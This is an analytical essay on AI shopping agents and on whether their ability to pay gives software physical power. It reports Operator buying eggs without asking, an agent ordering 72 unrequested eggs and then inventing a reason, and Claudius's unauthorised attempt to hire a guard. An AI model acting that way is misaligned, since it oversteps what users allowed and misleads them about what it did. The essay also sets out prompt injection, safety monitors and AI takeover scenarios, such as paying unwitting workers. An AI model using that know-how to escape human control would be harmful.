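# AI shopping agents as evidence that software can turn money into physical effects

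## How an AI agent's order becomes a delivery

A shopping agent is an AI agent that searches for goods or services, fills a cart and, if its user allows it, places the order. A chatbot can draft an email, but an AI agent can also send it and can work through a task without step-by-step instructions, as Ortutay explained in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Since 2025, several large technology companies have offered shopping agents. Some of the orders these agents place are for groceries, which a person takes off a shelf and carries to a customer's door.

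Such orders have become evidence in an argument about the dangers of AI. A program that can buy things looks like a counterexample to one reason people give for not worrying, which is that software has no body and so cannot do anything physical. The strength of this counterexample depends on how much of an order the program carries out and how much people and firms do for it.

An AI agent can go wrong because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its users and developers did not intend. It can also go wrong through prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text that an outsider planted in a page or message as an instruction. Shopping agents are exposed to prompt injection because they read many pages written by strangers. For instance, a dishonest seller might hide a line in a product listing that tells any visiting agent to choose the more expensive model. OpenAI, the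 company behind ChatGPT, says its protections against hidden instructions lower this risk but do not remove it, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

### One order, step by step

In December 2025, for example, OpenAI and the North American grocery delivery company Instacart put a checkout inside ChatGPT. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) imagined a user who wants the ingredients for an apple pie.

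A person types a request, such as "apple pie ingredients". Instacart's app, with help from OpenAI's models, then looks for suitable items at local shops and puts them in a cart. The customer hasn't specified which flour to buy or how many apples, so the software has to choose. Instacart fills some of these gaps from its own records of what people like to buy. Instacart's *Ordering Groceries With an AI Agent, Like OpenAI's Operator* gives the example of a customer who wants orange juice without pulp.

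Someone has to log in before the order can proceed. In the 2025 version, the customer did this by connecting an Instacart account to ChatGPT. OpenAI's current agent can sign in to a website itself, using a saved password, once the user approves. It then stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor, so one approval can cover several later visits.

Grocery accounts normally store a delivery address, which a person entered when opening the account or placing an earlier order, so the agent usually doesn't have to choose one. The delivery firm's software checks whether any nearby shop serves that address.

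The agent then returns the order to the customer, who reviews the cart and agrees to pay. Firms handle the rest, mostly with their own software. In the Instacart case, the payment company Stripe processed the charge. With any card payment, the issuing bank can still decline the charge. The seller must also accept the order. It may have run out of an item, or it may not want orders from AI agents. Some retailers ban agents from their sites, as Steele reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

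Physical work begins only after these steps, when Instacart finds a worker, whom it also calls a shopper, to collect the goods from the store. In January 2025 Instacart said its network had more than 600,000 of these workers and more than 85,000 stores, and that more than half the time a worker was already in or near the right store when an order arrived. By that December the network had grown to nearly 100,000 stores, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Instacart debuts its new ChatGPT app* (2025). The worker who picks the order also drives it to the address and leaves it at the door, though other services split the job between a packer and a courier.

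The AI agent's part is over by the time a worker picks up a basket. Everything physical happens afterwards, through a system that firms built for human customers years before these agents existed. Because that system was already in place, OpenAI's purely digital product could quickly begin getting groceries delivered without OpenAI building a warehouse or hiring a driver. It also means that the agent does not control the goods themselves, so the flour stays on the shelf if the worker goes home.

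### Two ways to place the order

An agent can reach a shop's order system by operating the shop's ordinary website through a browser or by using a checkout that connects the chat service directly to the shop.

OpenAI took the browser route first. In January 2025 it released an agent called Operator to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer plan. *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes how the agent's model received screenshots of a web page and responded with mouse and keyboard actions such as clicking, scrolling and typing. OpenAI built the model by combining the image-reading ability of its GPT-4o model with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the success or failure of its attempts. Operator could try to order groceries on any site where a person could, without the shop providing a special connection. Users could also save prompts for repeated tasks,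 such as restocking through Instacart.

Operator still needed the user for some steps. OpenAI trained it to hand the browser back for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. It was also supposed to ask for approval before submitting an order and to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions. A second model monitored it for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task. These precautions were sensible, but Operator had only been trained to ask for approval and could fail to do so, whereas a payment system that requires the customer's fingerprint will not release money without it. In July 2025 OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent.

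On the direct route, an agent orders through messages between computers instead of by clicking. OpenAI and Stripe wrote a shared open-source format for these messages, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and OpenAI used it to launch Instant Checkout in 2025. The first sellers were Etsy and a limited group of merchants on Shopify, which runs online stores for other businesses. On 8 December, Instacart launched the first app with a checkout inside ChatGPT. Customers, including those on the free plan if they were logged in, could go from recipe to payment without leaving the conversation. An agent on this route can buy only from sellers who have chosen to connect.

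Instant Checkout no longer runs in its original form. In March 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that it was "moving to Apps", small programs that retailers run inside ChatGPT. Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version was not flexible enough, and said merchants would use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) still described the effort as over.

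The reasons were commercial. A checkout has to keep up with stock levels, prices and sales tax, which Digital Commerce 360 suggested individual retailers' apps might handle better. A Walmart executive also told *WIRED* that shoppers who could pay inside ChatGPT completed a purchase only a third as often as those whom ChatGPT sent to Walmart's website, and Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) repeated the figure. Walmart has since built a ChatGPT app in which customers link their Walmart accounts and pay through Walmart.

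It is less clear whether the apple pie order could still be placed. Instacart's checkout may well have survived the change, because it already ran in an app, which is where OpenAI said such purchases were going. But neither the spokesperson's statement nor OpenAI's March announcement mentions Instacart's payment step, so there isn't enough evidence to describe the December 2025 arrangement as a current service.

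The browser route has fared better. Muse, Meta's agent launched in September 2026, opens its own web browser. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* (2026) reported that an inspection of Muse's app code had found three checkout paths. Stripe, which handles Muse's payments through its Link wallet, describes two ways to pay. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse can use a payment method the customer has already saved. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase. The virtual card does more to widen the range of shops Muse can buy from, because a shop that takes ordinary card payments doesn't have to sign up for anything.

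### What people can use in December 2026

OpenAI's current product is a personal agent called a Dot, which has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. OpenAI introduced Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying at least $100 a month, and opened them to the $20 plan, ChatGPT Plus, on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists them as available worldwide on Plus, Pro and business plans, now including the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

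Cost had been an obstacle, and an OpenAI executive had called Dots "compute-heavy" a month earlier. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company responded with a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which does the harder everyday tasks for about one-seventh of what GPT-6 Astra had cost. OpenAI measures this with its own test, LifeVal, which includes ordering groceries.

Not everyone who has a Dot, OpenAI's always-on AI agent, can use it to pay for purchases. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that checkout through ChatGPT Wallet, which gives the seller a substitute card number, is open only to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, and that the user still approves every purchase. To do so, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and passes a security check such as a face or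 fingerprint scan. Steele adds that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control.

Muse is cheaper and probably easier to get. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced it for the United States, free for most of what people need, with paid plans for heavier use. Only adults can use it, either in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta brought it to the United Kingdom in November, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the European Union on 7 December. *Meta's Muse can now shop for groceries through Gopuff* (Bussey, 2026) reported that American users can order groceries from the delivery company Gopuff within a Muse chat and receive them in as little as 15 minutes.

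Muse also stops for approval before it buys. A separate program, Sentinel, checks each action that Muse proposes and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Lower-risk tasks that the user has authorised before can go ahead, because Meta's executives worried that people who face constant requests would start approving them by reflex, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explained. But Meta says that each purchase needs its own approval, even when the customer has already connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

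Google's Buy for Me seems to work differently. The shopper chooses an item and sets conditions such as a price, and Google watches for a match. Chen (2026), in *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase*, wrote that the purchase then goes through automatically, with no manual checkout. Chen also wrote that the feature has been rolling out in the United States since November 2025, in Google Search and the Gemini app. If the account of the purchase is right, the shopper decides at the start, perhaps weeks before any money moves. Chen's article is weak evidence for this, though, because it is short and comes from a small trade outlet, and it may leave out a final confirmation.

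It is hard to say how many people shop this way. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, and Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September. Neither figure shows how many people have a Dot or how many have let one buy something.

Figures from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, come closer to measuring actual use. In the week ending 22 November 2026, Muse placed 51% of the agent orders that Forter detected, Grok (the AI system of Elon Musk's company SpaceX) 24% and ChatGPT 22%, according to Faisal's *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week* (2026). Google had 2% on Forter's own dashboard, which covered a slightly different week. These are shares of the orders on one company's network, so they rank the products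 but don't measure the size of the market. The average Muse order over the preceding 90 days was $219, which suggests that much of the spending goes on things other than groceries.

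## The objection that software cannot act physically, and the reply that it can pay

People who aren't worried about AI because it has no body may mean that a program cannot affect the physical world at all, that it needs help from people who could refuse, or that it could never get enough help to do anything terrible. A grocery order bears on each claim differently.

### The absolute version

The absolute version of the objection is the claim that software without a body cannot cause physical effects at all.

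1. Only something with a body can cause physical effects.
2. Software has no body.
3. So software cannot cause physical effects.

Few people who have written about AI at length would defend the claim that software cannot act physically. The economics blogger Noah Smith came close in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). Smith was writing soon after the release of ChatGPT, and his complaint about large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, was that "all they do is talk". He quoted a scenario in which AI systems break into a bank and pay people to work for them, and answered that language models can't deal with a bank unless engineers build and train them to do exactly that. But he also allowed that a chatbot might in principle talk people into destructive acts, which are physical effects, so he did not rule out such effects entirely. The absolute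 claim is easier to find in casual remarks. One reader commenting at Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, mocked predictions of an AI that builds an army "without any actual physical abilities".

Premise 2 can be accepted here, since a data centre is a physical object but cannot pick anything up. Premise 1 was already false before anyone built a shopping agent. Lee, who is sceptical about AI takeover, lists three counterexamples in his 2023 essay for Understanding AI, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. In 2010 a computer worm slowed Iran's enrichment of uranium. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries gasoline to the southeastern United States, shut the pipeline for a few days.

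Shopping agents are a somewhat better counterexample than the hacking cases, because the agent makes some of the choices itself, while someone could reply that the hackers caused these effects and the software was only their tool. The user still wanted the flour, but the absolute version of the objection is only about whether software needs a body to cause physical effects, regardless of who wanted them.

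### The dependence version

The dependence version of the objection is the claim that software can cause physical effects only through people and firms, who can refuse.

1. Software without a body can change the physical world only if people or firms do something for it.
2. People and firms can refuse.
3. So software can cause only the physical effects that people and firms go along with.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker defends this version of the objection in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He writes that an AI seeking power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. It would need faster processors, the infrastructure that supplies them and robotic limbs. Pinker thinks it could not get these unless its victims worked to give it control of much of the engineered world.

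The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk. He imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into a carrier. Even if Hawking learned everything there is to know about cats, he couldn't get the cat into the carrier if it didn't want to go. Cegłowski argued that an AI on a server would start in the same position, because it would have to talk to people to achieve its goals.

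Lee argued in Understanding AI that people would refuse because they trust old friends more than strangers, and because a conversation in person persuades them better than a phone call or an email. An AI has no friends or family and cannot meet anyone. It might trick a few gullible people into sending it money, but Lee thinks it would really need co-conspirators who would work on a project for months or years and hide it from everyone close to them. He finds it hard to imagine an AI inspiring that kind of loyalty in many people.

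Premise 1 has exceptions. Three years after his first essay, Smith pointed out in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that nearly all farm machinery in the developed world now runs on software. An AI that wrote that software, or broke into it, could stop the tractors without anyone's agreement. Outside cases like this, Smith expects AI to need people as its physical agents for years to come. He is more worried about AI than he was in 2023, and his view on this point is now close to the dependence version.

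The argument is valid, and for most kinds of physical work its conclusion is probably true today. But a dictator can also do only what other people go along with, so the dependence version is reassuring only if people would in fact refuse when it mattered. Pinker, Cegłowski and Lee argue mainly for this further claim. In these passages, all three picture an AI that has to win people over by charm, trickery or argument, and none considers an AI that offers people their usual rate for a job.

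The ability to pay weakens the cat example, because Hawking could have paid a neighbour to put his cat in the carrier. If the cat is supposed to stand for people, the comparison also fails because cats, unlike people, don't work for money.

### The scale version

According to the scale version of the objection, anything software can obtain through people and firms is too little, or of the wrong kind, to cause a catastrophe.

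1. A catastrophe would take a great deal of physical capacity, such as factories, equipment and years of skilled labour.
2. Until robots can do most physical work, software can get this capacity only through people and firms.
3. People and firms would not supply enough of it, or the right kind, to software that meant to do harm.
4. So until then, software that meant to do harm could not cause a catastrophe.

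Lee illustrates the objection with the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that one might be possible, but he couldn't build it himself. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, and the project that followed took six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of people. When the bombs were ready, President Truman decided what to do with them. Lee argues that an AI with an idea for a new weapon would be in Szilard's position and would find it even harder to control the result.

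Lee also argues that an AI that wiped out humanity would lose the people who maintain the systems it runs on. Data centres, power lines and phone networks need constant repair by a large staff. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he wrote in Understanding AI, the internet would soon stop working, along with any AI that ran on it.

Lee draws from this a policy he calls physicalism, of keeping people firmly in control of the physical world. Operators should protect power plants and factories from hacking and keep safety-critical computers off the internet. Governments and companies should also be cautious about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones. The list is sensible, and as Lee says, most of it would be worth doing even if no AI ever went wrong. But it covers only machines and leaves out bank accounts and payment cards, although money is how most people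 get control of physical things.

### The reply from payment

The reply from payment fills that gap.

1. Some AI agents can spend money.
2. Money buys physical work from people who need not know its purpose.
3. So an AI agent that can spend money can cause physical effects.

The idea is older than shopping agents. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote of an AI that bribes or persuades a person "who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Smith quotes the passage in Noahpinion. A reader made the same point in the comments under Lee's 2023 essay at Understanding AI. The reader said they could earn money at any number of remote jobs and use it to hire people in cities they would never visit, and asked why an AI couldn't do the same. The reader added that any attempt to stop AI from spending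 money would meet extreme economic pressure.

That prediction has held up well. Smith said in 2023 that engineers would first have to build and train language models to handle payments, and OpenAI, Meta and Stripe have since done so because customers want it.

One reader at Understanding AI objected to talk of people paying AIs, because an AI is not a legal or financial entity and it is unclear what it would mean for money to go to one. The reader is right about ownership, but this doesn't refute premise 1, because an agent can spend money it doesn't own, as an employee does with a company card. A more serious qualification is that with most current products the user approves each purchase, so "can spend" means roughly "can spend with a person's approval". That is enough for the conclusion in line 3, but a conclusion about a misaligned agent would require payment authority that its user had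 not meant to give or had stopped checking.

Premise 2 is true of a great deal of work. A courier doesn't ask why someone wants flour. Another reader commenting on Lee's essay at Understanding AI gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where people follow a machine's directions to take items off shelves and pack them. This reader argued that if a hostile AI got into the warehouse's computers, the packers wouldn't know. The example involves a break-in, but the packers also wouldn't know if an AI had simply bought the items.

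It does not apply to all work, because anyone competent enough to do certain jobs can tell what they are for. An engineer who designs a guidance system, for example, knows roughly what it is for. So premise 2 should be that money buys *some* physical work from people who need not know its purpose. The conclusion still follows, since it is only that the agent can cause some physical effects.

### The person in the room

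The conclusion may also not follow from the premises. The courier chose to deliver the groceries and could have stayed at home, so perhaps the courier caused the delivery and the agent only requested it.

A woman who cannot leave her room but has a telephone and a bank account can have groceries delivered, a fence painted on the other side of the country, or a piano moved out of a house she has never seen. Everyone she pays could have refused, but it would still be very odd to say that she had no effect on the piano. If she can cause physical effects from her room, then doing so doesn't require a body near the piano, and the absolute version of the objection is false.

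In the example, she uses her body only to talk on the phone and authorise payments, and software can do both.

The same woman also depends heavily on other people. The bank can freeze her account, and anyone with access to the telephone line can cut it. She has only other people's word, or their photographs, that the fence is now green. If she asks the painter for something alarming, the painter may call the police. She still has power, but it is limited to what strangers will do for money without asking many questions.

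In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that an AI could get outside help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people, and they point to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that walls alone make a person harmless, but a weaker answer to Lee. A crime boss arrives in prison with a gang, a reputation and years of favours owed, most of which the boss acquired in person. An AI would have to build all of this from nothing or do without it.

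Yudkowsky and Soares do have some evidence that software can gain a following. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model given to flattering its users, so many of them demanded it back that some OpenAI researchers were surprised. In another case, a language model's output led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares stress in the supplement that neither system was trying to gather a crowd. That is fair, but the people who turned up believed they were going to a parade. People will do harmless things on the basis of a program's output, but these cases are weak evidence of what they would do if the request were strange or the work lasted for months.

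### Karnofsky's other planet

Before Lee wrote his essay, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had given a longer answer in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and so should also worry about a large population of AIs without bodies.

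To estimate the size of the population, Karnofsky supposes that training the first AI able to do any job a remote worker can do takes about 10<sup>30</sup> computer operations, and that running it takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is around 6% of the world's working-age population, before the copies have earned anything to pay for more computers. Karnofsky offers these figures as an illustration, and they rest on an estimate of what such an AI might need in about 2036.

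He suggests that the copies could make money from research and trading, recruit human allies and operate robots remotely. The allies would make some purchases for them. For others, an AI could sign an agreement digitally and wire the funds itself, which no longer sounds far-fetched in 2026.

The comparison shows that distance doesn't make someone harmless. People on another planet would be about as far from our physical world as they could get, and we would still fear them. But most of that fear comes from how many of them there are. If the planet held only one competent person with a debit card, we would probably worry only about fraud. The ability to pay therefore shows that the AIs could act here at all, but Karnofsky also has to rely on their numbers, coordination and hostility to show that they could win.

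When the reader who raised the point about remote jobs linked to Karnofsky's post, Lee replied in the comments at Understanding AI that he knew the post and had left it out for reasons of space. He was not convinced by the step where the AIs build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, he argued, can't just start building weapons factories. Large factories need permits almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Workers will figure out what they are building, and some of them will report it. A remote island would need ports and an airport first, and the US government would notice the deliveries.

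This is the best sceptical argument because it counts against the catastrophe even if the reply from payment is entirely correct. It also shows a limit that a larger budget would not remove. Very large purchases prompt questions about what the goods are for, while small ones rarely do. An AI could hire a chief executive, but that person would either know the real purpose, which brings back the problem of loyalty, or have no good answer when officials asked about it.

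The argument is much less effective against plans that don't need anything like an army. Lee admits that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might think of something he can't. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on this possibility, suggesting in If Anyone Builds It that such an AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory. If that is right, premise 1 of the scale version is false, and Lee's points about permits and ports are irrelevant. But this is a claim about what a superintelligence could invent, and today's agents' ability to buy things is almost no evidence for it.

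### What the reply would still have to show

The reply that software can pay people cannot refute the objection, as written, that software depends on people to act physically, because paying people is a way of depending on them. Only machines that did the work without people could refute it. The reply can still be used against the added premise that people would refuse when it mattered.

For that it would need to establish several more things about a harmful plan. The agent would have to be able to pay without the approval of anyone who would object. The people it paid would have to see only tasks that looked ordinary, and anyone in a position to see the whole plan, such as a bank or a large supplier, would have to fail to recognise it in time. If some people refused, others would have to take the job. Lee doubts that the plan would go unrecognised. In a later exchange with readers at Understanding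 AI, he argued that if a stranger started asking many employees of one company oddly specific questions, the company would probably notice the pattern and tell its staff to stop answering. Some firms would, but others are bad at this, as another reader replied, and phishing regularly works on large organisations.

The reply defeats the scale version of the objection only if unremarkable work of this kind can add up to a catastrophe, through either a very large number of ordinary purchases or a small number of purchases. Time is a difficulty in both cases. Lee wrote in the same exchange that a million AIs could design a rocket much faster than human engineers, but somebody still has to build and test it, and AI can speed up those steps only a little. One reader objected that engineers get new skyscrapers right the first time, without any failed prototypes. That is true, but they rely on more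 than a century of experience with tall buildings, and crews still have to construct each one.

Lee's argument about upkeep is easier to answer. The need for upkeep would deter an AI that wanted to keep running and understood what that required, but a misaligned agent might have another aim or misjudge the consequences. A disaster could also kill a great many people while leaving enough technicians alive to keep the servers on.

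Smith's 2023 Noahpinion essay raises a harder problem for the reply. He argued that if some people would do something monstrous for a fee, a human zealot or despot will sooner or later pay them. He concluded that societies should make their most dangerous systems robust against human madness, and that slowing AI down would do little to help. An AI with money has the same sellers to choose from as a malicious person with money, and so far no purchase from those sellers has ended the world. Anyone making the reply therefore has to identify something that an AI buyer could do and a rich, patient human criminal could not. One candidate is working as hundreds of millions of copies, as in Karnofsky's scenario, though the copies would have to get past the same banks and sellers.

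## What the orders placed so far show

How much an order proves about AI depends on how much of the order the AI decided. To help judge this, the table shows who set the goal, whose money paid for the goods, who approved the purchase and who did the physical work, for a routine order and for three cases in which something went wrong.

| Order | Who set the goal? | Whose money? | Who approved the purchase? | Who did the physical work? |
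|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine order, such as groceries | The user | The user's | The user | Shop workers and a courier |
| A dozen eggs, February 2025 | The user, who asked only for a search | The user's | Nobody | An Instacart worker |
| 72 eggs, November 2026 | The user, whose shopping list had no eggs on it | The user's | The user, by checking out the cart | Probably shop workers and a courier |
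| PlayStation 5 and live fish for an office kiosk, 2025 | The kiosk's makers, who wanted a profit, and journalists, who wanted free things | The kiosk's own budget | A reporter had to approve purchases at that stage | Delivery workers, and the reporter who stocked the shelves |

As far as anyone has reported, people moved the goods for every order. So none of these orders is evidence against the dependence version of the objection, that software can act physically only through people who can refuse. The orders differ in who decided to buy.

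### Routine orders

Some of the best evidence about routine orders comes from a company's own count, because journalists seldom write about groceries that arrive as ordered. In February 2026 the Chinese technology company Alibaba began a New Year promotion worth 3 billion yuan, about $430 million, in its chatbot app, Qwen. Customers can ask the app for food or drinks and pay within the conversation. At a launch event for these functions, a presenter asked for 40 cups of bubble tea from a local chain, and the app placed the order. *Qwen App's CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders* (Wang, 2026), written for Alibaba's own news site, reported more than 120 million orders in the promotion's first six days. About 1.56 million people aged 60 or over bought something online for the first time.

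The physical side of the orders was familiar. A photograph in Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026) shows delivery drivers queuing outside a milk-tea shop in Zhengzhou on the first day of the giveaway. The app, however, crashed because so many new users arrived at once.

The total overstates the number of deliveries, because Qwen also sells flights and cinema tickets. Alibaba was also paying people to try the app, with vouchers worth 25 yuan each, according to Caixin. At that value, 120 million vouchers would cost 3 billion yuan, the whole value of the promotion, so Alibaba may have paid for a large part of what its customers ordered. The campaign is good evidence that ordinary shops and couriers can handle very large numbers of AI-placed orders, though only weak evidence that people want to shop this way at full price.

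Americans are more hesitant about letting AI pay. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would hand over routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an AI complete a purchase alone. Much of the industry has built for these customers. For example, the assistant that Instacart began rolling out in June 2026 puts together a grocery cart from a conversation (PYMNTS, *Instacart Reports Agentic AI Assistant Drives Bigger Grocery Orders*, 2026).

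### Two deliveries of eggs

In February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey A. Fowler asked Operator, the browser agent OpenAI had released a month earlier, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He gave it his address, along with his logins for grocery delivery services so that it could compare prices, but didn't think about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, according to Fowler's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025). Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his phone alerted him to a purchase. Operator had ordered a dozen eggs, which later arrived at his door. They cost $13.19, and the tip and fees brought the total to $31.43.

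The charges other than the eggs themselves came to $18.24. That was enough to have a stranger take a carton off a shelf and bring it to a house. A program had decided to place the order, although nobody had asked it to buy anything.

OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which were supposed to make it ask the user before any purchase. The company said it was examining why the agent "occasionally" didn't ask. It had begun tightening its confirmation requirements and getting better at detecting ambiguous situations where the agent should ask. The word "occasionally" suggests that Operator had also failed to ask other users, though not necessarily about purchases.

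A human approved the order that led to the second delivery. In November 2026 Matt Smith, who works for an investment firm, received 72 eggs after giving an AI agent a photo of his shopping list. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, recounts Smith's exchange with the agent from a screenshot he posted. The agent had put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart, and Smith had checked out. When Smith demanded an explanation, the agent first replied that it could find no note of why it had chosen four. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, but eggs were not on the list.

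One screenshot is weak evidence, and the agent's own explanation adds little, because a language model can give plausible reasons for its actions even when it has no record of the real ones. But the basic mistake is easy to believe, because people use a shopping agent to avoid going through a grocery list item by item, and checking the cart properly means doing just that. Smith did give his approval, but this didn't stop an error he could have seen in the cart.

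### The newsroom kiosk

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave an AI agent much more freedom than either egg buyer had. In mid-November 2025, Anthropic and a startup called Andon Labs set up a kiosk in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. A customised Claude model named Claudius ran it, with a starting balance of $1,000 and instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products. Claudius searched for goods, set prices and haggled with journalists in the newsroom's chat app.

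The kiosk in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) was a cabinet with a fridge attached. It had no sensors or robotics, so the article's reporter had to receive the goods, shelve them and log the stock.

At first Claudius refused to order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Another invented a company rule that it had to stop charging, and Claudius cut every price to zero. Around the same time it agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, supposedly for marketing, and a live betta fish. Both arrived, and Claudius gave them away. By then it had a deficit of more than $1,000.

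A person still had to approve each purchase when the PlayStation was ordered, so the AI did not buy it on its own authority. Only a later version of Claudius, running on a newer model, could place orders by itself, and its limit of $80 per order was far too low for a PlayStation. That version also answered to an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash. A journalist forged board minutes suspending Cash's authority. Claudius warned Cash that the minutes looked fabricated, and Cash asked for proof but eventually gave in, and everything was free again.

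An ordinary shopping agent is probably harder to manipulate than the losses suggest. The journalists were trying to break the system, as Anthropic wanted, and an Anthropic manager told The Wall Street Journal that this model had fewer guardrails than the Claude models the public uses. In Anthropic's own offices, where Claudius also ran shops, it became much better at finding goods and selling them at a profit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributed many of the remaining problems to the model's training to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. In those offices, it could not pay for anything without a human.

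A smaller episode from the office shops is more interesting for the argument about physical action. An employee told Claudius that people were taking things from its fridge without paying. Although nobody had suggested hiring a guard, Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage. It backed off when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius had no body to deal with the thefts itself but had some experience of paying for things, and it tried to pay a person to act for it.

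Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 the office vending machine had led to shops and cafes run by AI.

### What the cases establish

Fowler's eggs reached his door because of a program's decision, and that one delivery is enough to refute the absolute version of the objection, that software without a body cannot cause physical effects at all. Another 120 million deliveries don't make the refutation any stronger, but the routine orders are evidence that it is ordinary and cheap for software to get something delivered.

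None of the cases shows an agent pursuing a hidden aim. Operator reported the egg purchase in its own window afterwards, although it gave the total as $19.68. Smith's agent left the four cartons in a cart that he could inspect. Claudius disobeyed its instructions to make a profit, but it did so in front of the whole newsroom, and the people who gained were the journalists who had persuaded it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists both 2025 cases (*Incident 1028* and *Incident 1313*) as unintentional and attributes them to a lack of capability or robustness. These labels fit the facts, but they are weak evidence because software assigned them.

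These cases became known because they surprised somebody. An order that served a hidden aim might look exactly like a routine one, so the public record can't rule out such orders, but it also gives no reason to think that any have happened.

### Whether the user is the one acting

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the AI isn't the one acting, because the user wants the flour, pays for it and approves the purchase. On this view, the agent is a tool for placing orders, like a telephone, rather than a physical actor.

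The sceptic is mostly right about routine orders. The agent may pick the brand of flour, but the user sees the choice and can change it. Routine orders are therefore poor evidence about what an agent might do against its user's wishes, though the absolute version of the sceptic's claim is still wrong.

Fowler's order is much harder to describe this way. He did set a goal, but it was to learn a price. His money paid for the eggs, but he hadn't offered it, and he approved nothing. The decision to buy came from Operator. A sceptic might say that Fowler acted when he handed over his logins, but that only made the purchase possible, just as giving a house-sitter the keys only makes it possible for the house-sitter to throw a party.

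Smith's order weakens the reply less, because he approved it. But his approval doesn't explain why the order included 72 eggs. He hadn't asked for any, and the agent added them by copying his list incorrectly. It seems fairest to say that Smith made the purchase and the agent chose the eggs.

The kiosk is harder to classify. The journalists wanted the PlayStation, argued for it and got it, so a sceptic can reasonably say that they acted through Claudius, as a con artist acts through a victim. But the victim still acts, and Claudius had to reverse its decision before there was a purchase for anyone to approve. The purchases of up to $80 that the later version could make without approval would be better evidence against the sceptic, but the Journal's article doesn't describe any particular one.

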